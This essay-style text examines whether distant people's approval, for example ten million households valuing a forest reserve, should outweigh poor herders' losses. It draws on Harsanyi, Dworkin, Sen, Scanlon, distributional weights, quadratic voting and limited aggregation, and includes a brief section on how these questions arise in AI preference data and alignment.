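John Harsanyi, a Nobel laureate in economics, was a utilitarian, meaning that he judged policies by their total or average effect on everyone's welfare. He asked people to compare societies as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in them. A rational person in that position, he argued, would choose the society with the highest average utility:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} U_j$$

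where $U_j$ is the utility of person $j$ and $n$ is the number of people. In the reserve example, this means accepting a 1 in 10,001 chance of being in a household that loses half its income, in return for a near-certain gain worth $2.

Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the formula, even when a person would keep them after careful thought. He reasoned that utilitarians help other people out of general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt another.

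The philosopher R. M. Hare thought utilitarians could do without such exclusions because nobody in real life hates strongly enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. But even weak hatred can outweigh it if enough people share it. If each distant household would pay just over five cents a year to see the herders gone, the households' malice alone would outweigh the herders' $500,000 loss.

Removing malice would probably change little in the reserve example, since most of the distant households presumably wish the herders no harm. It would also be hard, because few people admit to malice in a survey. Harsanyi wrote that a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate would be a major step forward. He later agreed with Dworkin that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences, including kind ones. C. Edwin Baker, a legal scholar, would exclude only preferences that deny other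 people's equal worth. Baker's rule would count the $2 for the forest but exclude five cents offered out of contempt for the herders.

In an essay reprinted in Nino's *Rights* (1992), T. M. Scanlon gives a reason for exclusion that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Suppose a religious majority desperately wants everybody to follow its practices, while the minority is lukewarm about religion. Scanlon says these differences in feeling are irrelevant to what religious freedom the minority should have. He would base rights on an objective account of how important various benefits and burdens are. Critics object that this imposes values on people who don't share them. Scanlon answers that the critics are appealing to respect for individual autonomy, which they don't derive from counting preferences either.

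On an account like Scanlon's, a family's food would presumably matter more than a stranger's wish for a forest, however strongly the stranger felt it. But someone must decide which benefits are important, and the people with the power to decide may live far away.

### Sen's two readers

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that preferences about other people's lives can bring two attractive principles into conflict. His example involves two people, called Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would rather make Prude read it.

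| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose people should decide for themselves what to read. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, Prude decides, so nobody should read it. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd decides, so Lewd should read it. Together, these imply that the best outcome is that Lewd reads the book, and the worst is that Prude does.

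But both men would rather Prude read the book than Lewd. Economists usually accept the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome is better. So Prude reading the book is better than Lewd reading it. Each of the three outcomes is then worse than one of the others, so there is no best choice.

If the government ignored what each man wanted for the other, Lewd would read the book and the conflict would disappear. This supports Dworkin's exclusion, but both men would prefer a different outcome. Defenders of the Pareto principle ask why anyone should follow a rule that leaves everybody less satisfied.

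One answer is to let people trade their rights. Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd promised not to. Sen objected that such a contract would be hard to enforce without spying on people's private reading. Land is easier to observe, as the Ugandan trial of forest payments showed. Distant people could then make an offer that local people can decline, but their wishes would not be a reason to take the land without consent.

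### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff thinks economists misunderstand distant approval when they treat it as a want. He described asking his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few expected to visit the valley if it stayed wild, and many more expected to visit the resort. Yet almost all of them thought the government was wrong to allow the resort.

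The students wanted to ski as consumers, but as citizens they had a view about what the country should do with public land. Sagoff argues that such a view can be well or badly reasoned, and that the amount someone would pay for it doesn't show how well reasoned it is. Courts likewise don't decide cases by asking what each juror would pay for a conviction.

Economists can reply that citizens also have to consider costs. The Exxon Valdez survey asked people how they would vote on a programme that would cost them a stated amount in tax, which is a question for a citizen as much as for a consumer. If someone would give up $30 to prevent a spill, the economist doesn't need to know whether the motive is pleasure or duty.

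That reply works better for predicting a vote than for measuring welfare. A person who votes for a tax out of duty may be no better off when it passes. In that case, the $30 is evidence of what she thinks is right, and it would be odd to count it as a benefit to her.

Under Sagoff's argument, distant approval doesn't count in the economist's total but still counts in politics, where local people may do no better, as Colorado's ranchers found. Sagoff wants public debate to depend more on reasons than on how many people take each side, so a rancher with a good argument should be able to persuade people who will never encounter a wolf. But voters, most of whom live in cities, still decide which arguments are good.

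### Sympathy for the people who lose

Distant people may care about the herders as well as the forest. An economist who counts this sympathy has to count it for losses as well as gains, or the total will be wrong.

In a version of the reserve example, the plan gives local people $100,000 a year in rangers' wages but takes away $600,000 in grazing and wood, so their net loss is still $500,000. If each distant household would give up a millionth of a dollar for every extra dollar the local people receive, ten million households would together give up $10 for each local dollar. A survey that mentions the new jobs but not the lost grazing will record the households' concern about the jobs but not their concern about the grazing.

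| What the analyst counts | Gains | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local people's own gains and losses | +$0.1 million | −$0.6 million | −$0.5 million |
| The same, plus distant sympathy for the gains | +$1.1 million | −$0.6 million | +$0.5 million |
| The same, plus distant sympathy for gains and losses | +$1.1 million | −$6.6 million | −$5.5 million |

Counting sympathy for the gains alone makes a harmful plan look beneficial. If $G$ is the local gain, $L$ the local loss and $k$ the distant concern for each local dollar, the complete total is

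$$(G - L)(1 + k)$$

Since $1+k$ is positive, sympathy can make a local gain or loss look larger but can never turn a gain into a loss or a loss into a gain. Many economists therefore leave such sympathy out of cost–benefit analysis.

Sympathy can still change the comparison between local people and the forest. If each distant household would pay $2 for the forest and $1.95 to spare the thousand families their loss, the reserve breaks even. These amounts are plausible, since Coloradans who voted to reintroduce wolves said they would pay more to compensate ranchers than for the wolves. A survey with questions only about wolves would not have measured their willingness to compensate ranchers.

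Counting sympathy is not obviously fair, because popular victims would then count for more than unpopular ones with the same losses. It can also penalise kindness. Suppose two families are equally hungry and there is one sack of rice. One family would be glad for its neighbours to have it, but the neighbours want it for themselves. If that gladness counts as a benefit, giving the rice to the neighbours counts as benefiting both families, so the kinder family goes hungry.

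A distant household may also be selective in its sympathy, wanting herders to have a clinic but not cash, or to keep their traditional houses when the herders would rather have tin roofs. Economists call this paternalistic altruism. The formula doesn't cover it because the household values particular things in the herders' lives rather than the herders' own judgement of what is good for them.

An analyst can be consistent either by counting sympathy for both gains and losses or by leaving sympathy out. Many conservation surveys do neither, because they describe the forest at length and barely mention the people who live beside it.

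### What exclusion would leave out

People who favour counting distant approval start, as Krutilla did, from the fact that the concern is real. But it isn't obvious whether the benefit is the satisfaction people feel or the forest's survival. Ng (1999), writing about concern for other people, would count the happiness a person feels when others do well, but not a concern that brings no such feeling. If loggers cut down the reserve's forest and officials concealed the logging, the distant households would feel as happy as before, so under this rule, strangely, they would have lost nothing.

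In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi argues that people want actual results in the world, including the happiness of others, and would not choose to live in a fool's paradise. Parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy, and their own pleasure is secondary. By the same reasoning, households that want a forest to survive lose something when it is gone, even if they never find out.

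Harsanyi adds a condition that could reduce the $20 million. He would base utility on informed preferences, meaning those a person would have if they knew all the relevant information and made full use of it. A household may want the reserve only because it doesn't know that a thousand herding families will lose half their income. If it knew, it might prefer a smaller reserve, or one that comes with payments to the families.

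Excluding distant approval also sets its value at zero, which the people who want to exclude it may not intend. If nobody lived near a forest and a company could make one dollar by clearing it, an analysis that counted only personal preferences about using the forest would support letting the company go ahead. Few of the people who want to protect herders would accept that conclusion.

The case for counting distant approval is stronger when a decision affects animals or people not yet born. A wolf can't vote or answer a survey, and neither can someone who will be born in 2100, so their interests may affect the decision only through living people who care about them. Most British campaigners against colonial slavery never visited the colonies, but officials could have justified abolition solely by the harm to the enslaved people. In a dispute about wolves, by contrast, excluding distant supporters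 may leave nobody on the animals' side.

This is a good reason to give animals and future people some protection, but a poor reason to base the amount on how many supporters they have. An elephant doesn't suffer more because a film has made elephants popular, and a less appealing species may need more help. Distant supporters may also ask for things that don't benefit the animals, such as larger herds when each animal would be better off in a smaller one. If animals have interests that matter, officials should estimate them directly where they can. Ng would not simply accept living people's views about the future either, because he would discount even informed preferences that give too little weight to future welfare.

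### Benefit or evidence?

Michael Winger, a reader of Dworkin's essay, pointed out that any argument for welfare programmes or charity must rest on external preferences. Dworkin replied in The New York Review of Books in July 1976 that he had nothing against people holding such preferences, and that nobody could be a liberal without some. He objected to officials who treat a view's popularity as a reason to act on it, since majority support does not make a welfare programme fairer. An official can argue that equality is good, which critics can then dispute, but whether most people like equality is a separate question.

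Distant approval can therefore enter a decision either as a benefit to the people who approve or as their judgment about what is right. If it is a benefit, it can be summed, so twenty million households that value the forest at $2 each gain twice as much as ten million. They would also be no worse off if the government cut down the forest and paid each household $2. But someone who believes that the destruction would be wrong is likely to see the payment as a bribe.

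If distant approval is evidence that the forest ought to survive, more people strengthen that evidence only if they judge independently. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of being right and nobody influences anyone else. A majority of 101 such people will be right about 98% of the time, so asking ten million could raise that by only about two percentage points. If each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the crowd grows.

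In practice people watch the same films and hear from the same campaigns. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two people's errors, $n$ opinions carry roughly as much information as

$$n_{\text{independent}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

separate ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, ten million opinions are worth about ten. Willingness to pay matters less here too, since a rich person who offers $100 isn't a better judge of right and wrong than a poor one who offers $1.

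Even excellent evidence that the forest should survive would not show that the poorest families near it should bear the losses from protecting it. Those families know more than almost anyone else about what they would lose. An AI developer who collects approval should decide in advance whether to count it as a benefit or as evidence. Otherwise the same ten million answers can be counted twice, first as proof that a policy is right and then as the main benefit of carrying it out.

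### Where does the public end?

If distant approval counts, somebody has to decide whose approval to include. In 1986 the policy scholars Dale Whittington and Duncan MacRae called this the problem of standing, and their difficult cases included foreigners, criminals and future generations. A burglar gains from a theft, for example, but many economists would not count that gain as a benefit to society. Even a total that claims to include everybody therefore depends on decisions about whom and what to count.

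Researchers who estimate the value of a natural place have a similar problem, which they call the extent of the market: how far from the place to look for people who care about it. Arrow and colleagues give the example of the Nestucca oil spill, after which researchers sampled only households in Washington State and British Columbia. The researchers may have assumed that people elsewhere cared too little to be worth interviewing. Arrow and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that agencies of those two governments paid for the study and so defined the relevant public as their own residents.

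In a lawsuit, officials claim damages for a legally defined group, even if people outside it also suffer a loss. The researchers therefore know whose losses to count, but only because the law defines the group.

Without a legal boundary, the total may depend mainly on where researchers stop counting. Suppose each wider ring around a reserve contains ten times as many households as the ring inside it, while the average value per household falls to a fifth. Each ring then adds twice as much to the total as the one before. The outermost rings would add the most, but their estimates could be the least reliable, because the average value there may be only a few cents, less than respondents might add out of politeness.

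The boundary around whose preferences count can also exclude the people who lose. If a British study of a trophy ban counted only British residents, a Namibian guide's lost wages would count only to the extent that British residents cared about them. A government should at least use the same boundary for gains and losses. If it counts people's wish for a reserve in another country, it should also count the income that herders there would lose.

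### Preferences about other people in AI

AI developers already collect external preferences, usually without labelling them. An annotator who compares two chatbot answers may pick the one they would like to receive or the one they think other people should receive. Someone who disapproves of gambling might choose a refusal over a clear explanation of poker odds, even though someone else asked the question. A single choice between two answers mixes personal and external preferences, so developers could ask separately, "Would you want this answer if you had asked?" and "Should other adults be able to get it?"

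Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act on human goals, have debated a more extreme form of the problem. One long-standing proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have a powerful AI do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer. In one version, an imaginary delegate negotiates for each person. Critics point out that such a negotiation can reward people who wish others harm.

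For example, suppose Ann and Bob have $100 to divide, and if they can't agree, a coin toss decides who takes it all. Each would get $50 on average from the toss, so they agree to split the money evenly. Now suppose that Bob, if he won the toss, would also hurt Ann. She would count this as a loss of $100, and he would enjoy it as much as an extra $20. Ann's average result from the toss falls to zero and Bob's rises to $60. Under a standard bargaining rule, each gets their average result from the toss plus half of what they jointly gain by agreeing. They gain $40 by agreeing, so Ann gets $20 and Bob gets $80. Bob gets $30 more than in the even split because he wants to hurt Ann, even though he never does.

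Some researchers reply that limiting how strongly any one outcome can count would make extreme threats less effective, and that a well-designed system should not reward anyone for threatening harm. The limits may help against enormous threats, but the amounts here are modest, and Bob still gains.

One proposed fix would count a preference about Ann only if it expressed concern for her welfare or if she agreed to let it count. This would remove Bob's advantage and restore the even split. In the reserve example, the herders could veto any distant wish that was about them. But the distant households could answer that their wish is about trees, and a religious fanatic who wants unbelievers punished might say that his is about justice. Whoever writes the rule must decide what each preference is really about, as Dworkin had to.

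Other researchers hope to avoid the conflict by finding more general goals that people share. A person who hates that seafood exists and a person who loves it could both accept a world in which everyone eats what they like. Sceptics reply that people who agree on a general goal can still disagree about what to do. For example, herders and distant households might all want forests and families to thrive but disagree about whether a family may clear a hectare this year.

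The debate extends to preferences an AI system might have itself. Some researchers expect that an advanced AI with even slight concern for humans would leave them a small share of the world's resources, because helping someone normally involves asking what they want and stopping if they object. Others worry that the system might care about how humans live but not about what they want, or might have a slight preference for cruelty as well as kindness. Humans would then be in the herders' position, where a much more powerful party has preferences about how they live.

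## How much weight should each side get?

A government that decides to count approval from afar still needs a rule for weighing ten million small gains against a thousand large losses. The main candidate rules give different results for the reserve. The last column of this table shows each rule's result if the forest had ten times as many distant endorsers.

| Rule | 10 million distant households | 100 million distant households |
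|---|---|---|
| Give each household one vote | Create, 10,000 to 1 | Create, 100,000 to 1 |
| Add up dollars | Create, $20 million to $0.5 million | Create, $200 million to $0.5 million |
| Let households buy votes at a rising price | Create, 40 to 1 | Create, 400 to 1 |
| Add up well-being, using the logarithm of income | Reject, 333 units to 693 | Create, 3,333 units to 693 |
| Multiply dollars by British official weights | Reject, $20 million to $102 million | Create, $200 million to $102 million |
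| Weight each vote by what the household has at stake | Reject, 333 to 693 | Create, 3,333 to 693 |
| Put the worst off first | Reject | Reject |
| Let no household lose more than a tenth of its income | Reject | Reject |
| Ignore gains that are trivial beside the largest loss | Reject | Reject |
| Ask the local households for consent | They decide | They decide |

Each herding family loses half its income in both columns, but under three of the rules that loss is enough to stop the reserve in only one column.

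### Counting heads and adding dollars

When each household gets one vote, nobody has extra influence for being rich or educated. But in *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) argue that majority rule produces a tyranny of the majority, because it gives people with strong interests in the outcome no more weight than people with weak ones.

The result also depends on who may vote. Every national election gives most of the world's people a weight of zero. If only the thousand households beside the forest could vote, and all opposed the reserve, it would lose 1,000 to 0.

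Adding up dollars takes account of how much people gain or lose. A policy passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay them. The reserve passes easily. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British finance ministry's guidance on evaluating public projects, similarly defines "net present social value" as total benefits minus total costs, though it warns officials not to rely on any single figure.

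The usual defence of the test is that a government makes thousands of decisions, so a family that loses from one may gain from the next. If every decision raises the total, most people should end up richer, and taxes can help those who don't. This defence applies poorly to people who live beside forests, since they may lose from the same kind of policy repeatedly and get little from the state in between.

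Actually compensating the herders would remove most of the disagreement. Five cents a year from each distant household would raise the $500,000. Each distant household would still gain $1.95, the herders would be no poorer, and no rule in the table would give a reason to stop the reserve unless the herders refused consent. But if less than 2% of the money reached local people, as Peters estimated for the Ranomafana project, each distant household would have to pay more than $2.50, which is more than the reserve is worth to it.

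### What a dollar is worth to a poor family

A common way to allow for the difference in income between the two groups is to measure well-being by the logarithm of income, so that any given percentage change in income matters equally to everyone. If the reserve is worth as much to each distant household as $2 of extra income, the total gain and loss are

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \ln\frac{60{,}002}{60{,}000} \approx 333 \qquad\qquad 1{,}000 \times \ln\frac{1{,}000}{500} \approx 693$$

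The loss is now about twice the gain, so the reserve fails. The result reverses mostly because the herders are poor. If they earned $60,000 like everyone else and lost the same $500 each, their total loss would be about 8 units, and the reserve would pass comfortably.

But the gain still grows with every household that approves. The two sides are equal at about 20.8 million distant households, and above that number the reserve passes again. Using logarithms changes how many strangers it takes to outweigh a family's loss, but some people will object to there being any such number.

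Governments that want to correct for income usually multiply dollars by a distributional weight. HM Treasury sets the weight for a group, after adjusting incomes for household size, at

$$\text{weight} = \left(\frac{\text{median income in the country}}{\text{median income in the group}}\right)^{1.3}$$

The exponent measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. With an exponent of 1, a pound is worth twice as much to somebody with half the income, and with 1.3 it is worth about two and a half times as much. Officials who use these weights must also present the unweighted results.

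Economists disagree about the exponent. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* cites estimates from 1.0 to 1.5 and uses 1.0 when it compares present and future benefits. If the households in the example all live in one country with a national median of $60,000, the choice of exponent within that range matters a good deal.

| Exponent | Weight on a local dollar | Weighted local loss |
|---|---|---|
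| 1.0 | 60 | $30 million |
| 1.3 | 205 | $102 million |
| 1.5 | 465 | $232 million |

All three weighted losses exceed the distant gain of $20 million, so the reserve fails whichever estimate is right. With ten times as many endorsers, the gain would be $200 million, and the reserve would pass if the estimate were 1.0 or 1.3 but fail if it were 1.5. The result would then depend on a technical estimate that few of the people affected have heard of.

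These figures probably understate the loss because the weight depends on a family's income before the reserve, while each further dollar lost hurts more as the family gets poorer. With an exponent of 1, which corresponds to logarithmic well-being, the weighted loss is 1.5 times the gain, compared with 2.1 times in the logarithmic calculation.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) introduced a similar formula in November 2023, in its guidance document Circular A-4. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 until OMB rescinded it in early 2025. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends the method. Its author worked at the Food and Drug Administration in 2024 and worked on the first weighted analysis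 to appear in the Federal Register, where American agencies publish their rules. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, still supports updating the circular, with some caveats.

Critics mainly worry about waste. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* warns that applying the weights to property losses could be very inefficient. With a weight of 205, a government would accept a rule that cost distant households $200 for every dollar it saved a herder, when it could have taxed those households a few dollars and sent the herder the money. In *Advice on Guidance*, Blomquist would keep the main estimates in ordinary market values and show the effects on particular groups separately, so decision-makers can see both.

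The argument about waste holds if a government will actually send the money. Otherwise, the unweighted total shows only what compensation could have achieved. Weights also help only the people an analysis includes. Under British guidance, officials should assess costs and benefits for UK society, so a herder in Madagascar would generally get no weight.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

Another approach keeps the vote but gives more power to people with more to lose. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that power in any decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it. Equal votes make sense in a general election, when everybody has roughly the same amount at stake. But they think that when stakes are very unequal, equal power disrespects the people with most to lose, because it puts them at the mercy of people who are barely affected.

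*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) illustrates this with three people and three decisions. Each decision matters enormously to a different person and hardly at all to the other two, who oppose what that person wants. Each person loses 2–1 on the decision that matters most to them if votes are equal, but wins it if votes are weighted in proportion to stakes.

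Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove that weighted votes can lead to the same decisions as adding up well-being. Let $I_i$ measure how well person $i$'s interests fare, and let $f$ be a function that gives extra importance to gains for people who are badly off. Each person's vote on the reserve then has the weight

$$w_i = \left|\, f(I_i(\text{reserve})) - f(I_i(\text{no reserve})) \,\right|$$

If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the side with more well-being to gain, after the adjustment by $f$, wins. With the logarithm of income as the measure, a herder's vote counts as much as about 20,800 distant votes. The herders win by 693 to 333, but they lose if there are ten times as many endorsers. Both results are the same as in the logarithmic sum.

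Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote can be useful even when officials already know the stakes, because officials may know how much a decision affects people without knowing which option those people prefer. For example, some families beside the forest might want the reserve because they expect jobs as rangers.

Deciding what counts as a stake is harder. Brighouse and Fleurbaey define a stake as an effect on how well a person's life goes, so strong feelings alone aren't enough, and people with no stake get no vote. On a strict reading, a distant household that will never see the forest has no stake in it. On a looser one, the household does have a stake, because losing a forest it cares about makes its life go slightly worse. Whoever chooses between these readings decides whether ten million households vote or none do, and so has more power than any voter.

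Angell and Huseby admit that rich people could sometimes get extra votes because they own more. But they measure stakes by a person's control over their own life, which they think matters more to people who have little of it. A few poor people who might lose a site important to their way of life could therefore outweigh a billionaire with a large investment.

Quadratic voting tries to measure stakes without officials. People buy votes, and the price is the square of the number they buy, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. If each vote is worth $N$ dollars to somebody, they choose the number of votes $V$ that makes

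$$N V - V^2$$

as large as possible, which is $V = N/2$. Somebody who cares twice as much therefore buys twice as many votes. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, show that only a quadratic price has this effect. The result is best for total welfare, they argue, if people value votes in proportion to how much they value changing the outcome.

But people reveal how much they care by spending money, and the herders have very little. If a distant household buys votes in proportion to its $2 and a herder in proportion to $500, the reserve wins by 40 to 1, as it did when the government added up dollars. The calculation also assumes that the payments are too small to make anybody feel poorer, which is much less likely to be true for a family living on $1,000 a year.

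The Big Questions' *Quadratic Voting* (2018) describes a version Weyl prefers, which replaces money with credits. Everyone gets the same number of credits each year, say 100, to spend across all the referendums. This removes the advantage of wealth, but the herders would still lose. A household that spends all 100 credits on one issue gets ten votes, so the thousand families could cast 10,000 between them. The distant households could outvote them if each spent about a millionth of a credit to cast just over a thousandth of a vote. To cast 20,800 times as many votes as a distant household, a herder would need more than 400 million times as many credits.

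### Priority and floors

In the logarithmic sum, poor people get more weight only because a dollar improves their well-being more. Prioritarians also hold that the same improvement in well-being matters more if the person is badly off. A prioritarian who counted each herder's loss three times would need about 62 million distant households to justify the reserve, rather than 20.8 million. But as long as the extra weight is finite, enough endorsers will outweigh the loss.

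The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases from the philosopher Derek Parfit that help explain the appeal of priority. In one, a person called Blue faces 100 days of pain and many others face 10 days each. Doctors can spare either Blue or all the others all their pain. Many people would help Blue, even if treating the others prevented more pain in total. In the other case, everyone faces 100 days, and the doctors can either spare Blue all 100 or spare everyone, including Blue, 10. Parfit thinks they should clearly help everyone in this case.

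Blue could be spared the same 100 days in both cases, so the size of that benefit can't be the whole reason for helping Blue in the first case. Parfit's explanation is that Blue would otherwise be much worse off than the others. The herders would lose more than anyone else and are also the poorest, so we can't tell from judgments about the reserve which of these facts matters.

The extreme version of priority is maximin, under which a government chooses whatever is best for the worst-off people. The herders are the poorest group and the reserve would make them poorer, so a government following maximin would reject it however many people want it. The government would reject the reserve even if each herder lost only one dollar and the reserve saved a million slightly richer people from going blind.

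A harm floor is less extreme. It forbids any option that leaves a person or group below a set level of well-being, and allows the government to add up gains and losses above that level. Under the floor in the table, no household may lose more than a tenth of its income. The reserve fails as it stands but passes if the government pays each herding family $400 a year, which would cost each distant household four cents.

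Angell and Huseby argue that because everyone has equal moral worth, a government should not sacrifice some people's vital interests to benefit others, except in extreme cases. This is a reason for something like a floor, and bills of rights work in a similar way.

The main difficulty with a harm floor is choosing its level. If no family may lose more than 10% of its income, a million families could each lose 9.9% for a trivial gain elsewhere, while one family that would lose 10.1% could block a policy of enormous value. A floor set as a share of current income protects a mine owner's profits as firmly as a herder's food. A floor set at basic needs would avoid that, but the herders may already be below it. Developers who build harm floors into AI training have to make the same choice.

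### Paying to keep the forest or being paid to lose it

So far, the herders' loss has included only their lost income of $500 each. If the forest also gives them safety after a cyclone or a home they love, the size of the loss depends on whether the analyst measures what they would pay to keep the forest (WTP) or what they would accept to give it up (WTA).

Suppose losing the forest would hurt a family as much as losing a share $s$ of its income $y$. Under the logarithmic measure of well-being,

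$$\text{WTP} = s\,y \qquad\qquad \text{WTA} = \frac{s\,y}{1-s}$$

The two are almost equal when $s$ is small, and they separate quickly as it grows.

| How much losing the forest would hurt | Most all local households would pay to keep it | Least they would accept to lose it |
|---|---|---|
| As much as losing 50% of income | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| As much as losing 96% of income | $0.96 million | $24 million |

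In the second row, the distant households would pay $20 million for the reserve, so it passes easily if the analyst uses the herders' WTP and fails if the analyst uses their WTA. The thousand herding families together earn only $1 million a year, so an analyst who uses their WTP knows the result before surveying them.

For the distant households, the same formula gives a gap of far less than a cent, because $2 is a tiny share of their income. The real gap is probably wider, since people have other reasons to demand more for a loss, but income affects it almost only for the poor.

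The right measure depends on who is entitled to the forest. If the herders have a right to use it, the reserve takes something from them. Their loss is then the compensation they would accept, and the distant households' gain is what those households would pay for the reserve. If the forest is already a public reserve and the herders want to open it to grazing, the herders' gain is what they would pay for access, and the distant households' loss is the compensation they would accept.

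In the second row of the table, this makes the existing arrangement very hard to change. If the herders hold the right, the distant households can offer only $20 million for it, and the herders require $24 million. If the public holds the right, the herders can offer at most $0.96 million for something the distant households value at $20 million or more. Only the initial entitlement differs between the two cases.

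Around the Ankeniheny-Zahamena Corridor, the state and the farming families both claim the forest. If an economist asks the families what they would pay to use it, the economist has in effect accepted the state's claim, perhaps without noticing. A survey can't settle who holds the right to the forest, and economists need that settled before they can measure a gain or loss.

WTA also has a weakness. If a single family says that no sum would be enough, its WTA is infinite and the reserve fails. That family then has a veto, and anyone who thinks it should have one should defend that openly.

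### Can tiny gains outweigh a large loss?

Many people think that some losses are too serious for any number of tiny gains to justify. The best-known example is from Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Jones, who works at a television station, is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room and is getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him requires turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match with millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we should free Jones at once, however many people are watching.

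Under Scanlon's contractualism, an action is acceptable only if no one could reasonably reject the principle behind it, given the reasons others have for wanting that principle. In the theory's usual form, people can object only on their own behalf, so the viewers can't pool their complaints. Each viewer has to weigh 15 lost minutes of football against Jones's pain. Each distant household likewise has to weigh its $2 against half of a herder's income, so a herder could reasonably reject the reserve.

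If nobody may add up claims, however, some easy cases become difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from John Taurek in which a lifeguard can save five swimmers on one rock or one swimmer on another. Each of the six has the same complaint against being left to drown, so it seems the lifeguard should toss a coin. Contractualists reply that a coin toss would treat four of the five as if they weren't there. That reply works when the claims are equal, but in a case from Parfit they are unequal. One person would suffer agony for a hundred years, and a million people would each suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. The single person has the strongest complaint, yet most people would help the million.

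In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) acknowledges "some serious problems" with his formulation but still thinks it fruitful to ask whether we can justify our actions to other people.

Limited aggregation is a compromise that lets small claims add up against each other, but not against a much larger one. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, gives a precise version for health care. A person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be, and it is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. A hospital should add up only the relevant claims, so it could prevent many cases of paraplegia instead of saving one life, but no number of mild headaches would justify letting somebody die.

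To decide which claims are relevant, Voorhoeve asks what a decent person could insist on. Somebody about to become paraplegic may use their only medicine on themselves, even if a stranger will die without it, but nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache. By this test, a distant household's claim is relevant only if the household could insist that its $2 worth of satisfaction matters more than half a herder's income. Few people would think that defensible, so the claim is irrelevant, however many households share it.

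Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list, about these cases.

| Could enough cases outweigh one life? | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Paraplegia yes, headaches no (limited aggregation) | 63.9% |
| Neither (maximin) | 31.2% |
| Both (adding up all claims) | 4.1% |
| Headaches yes, paraplegia no | 0.8% |

Voorhoeve warns that the sample probably doesn't represent even philosophers. But if most people have views like those in the sample, very few would accept the rule that AI developers and economists use most often, in which every small preference adds to the total.

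Critics have found situations in which limited aggregation has strange implications. Suppose a rescuer should help 100 people facing mild impairment rather than 10 facing severe impairment. If the rescuer could also choose to save one dying person, they must now ignore the 100, because mild impairment is trivial beside death, and help the 10 instead. Defenders reply that letting the dying person die would be disrespectful if done to prevent mild impairments, but not if done to prevent severe ones. Tomlin (2017) finds this reply convincing in *On limited aggregation*.

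Tomlin has a better objection. A lifeboat crew is on its way to the 100 people facing mild impairment when it learns that a dying person is with them. If the crew must judge every claim against the strongest one present, the 100 mild claims no longer count. That leaves one death against 10 severe impairments, and on Tomlin's assumptions the 10 take priority. The crew would therefore have to turn around because the group it was going to save also includes someone who is dying.

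The obvious repair, judging each claim only against the claims on the other side, can make one person's impairment relevant and another person's identical impairment irrelevant, depending on who is in the opposing group. Tomlin thinks any version will either treat equal claims unequally or make a group less worth saving because somebody joined it.

In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, James Hart responds to a related challenge from Joe Horton. Hart agrees that a theory is absurd if adding more and stronger claims to the winning side can make it lose, but thinks a good version of limited aggregation can avoid that. No version can avoid a different oddity, in which two options that win separately lose when combined. On Hart's assumptions, five people losing a limb outweigh one death, and a thousand people losing a finger outweigh a hundred facing paraplegia. Yet a hospital choosing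 between the combined groups should save the dying person and the hundred rather than the five and the thousand.

Hart argues that this is tolerable because claims affect one another, as players in a football team do. The best eleven individuals may not make the best team. If Hart is right, a government that approves reserves one at a time can reach a different result from one that considers them as a package, and limited aggregation doesn't by itself determine which procedure to use.

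Horton also objects that limited aggregation leads to conflicting verdicts when people face risks repeatedly. Sparing somebody a headache seems worth a one-in-a-billion risk to another person's life. A hospital that accepts this trade a billion times should expect to prevent a billion headaches and cause one death. Limited aggregation forbids that outcome when the hospital faces the whole choice at once. *Aggregation and Reductio* (Wu 2021) shows that the same conflict arises without risk. Wu blames the assumptions about how a series of choices must fit together, which he thinks are doubtful for other reasons.

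These objections matter most when people on the same side have very different amounts at stake. In the reserve example, people on the same side have equal stakes, and a herder's stake is about 20,800 times as large as a distant household's, so limited aggregation gives a clear answer. But in a real reserve, the forest may also protect a hundred thousand farmers downstream from floods, and no version of the theory yet has an accepted way to combine their claims with everyone else's.

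### Asking for consent

All these rules let somebody else decide what the herders must give up. A right of consent lets the herders decide, at least about their own land, whether or not their reasons outweigh anyone else's.

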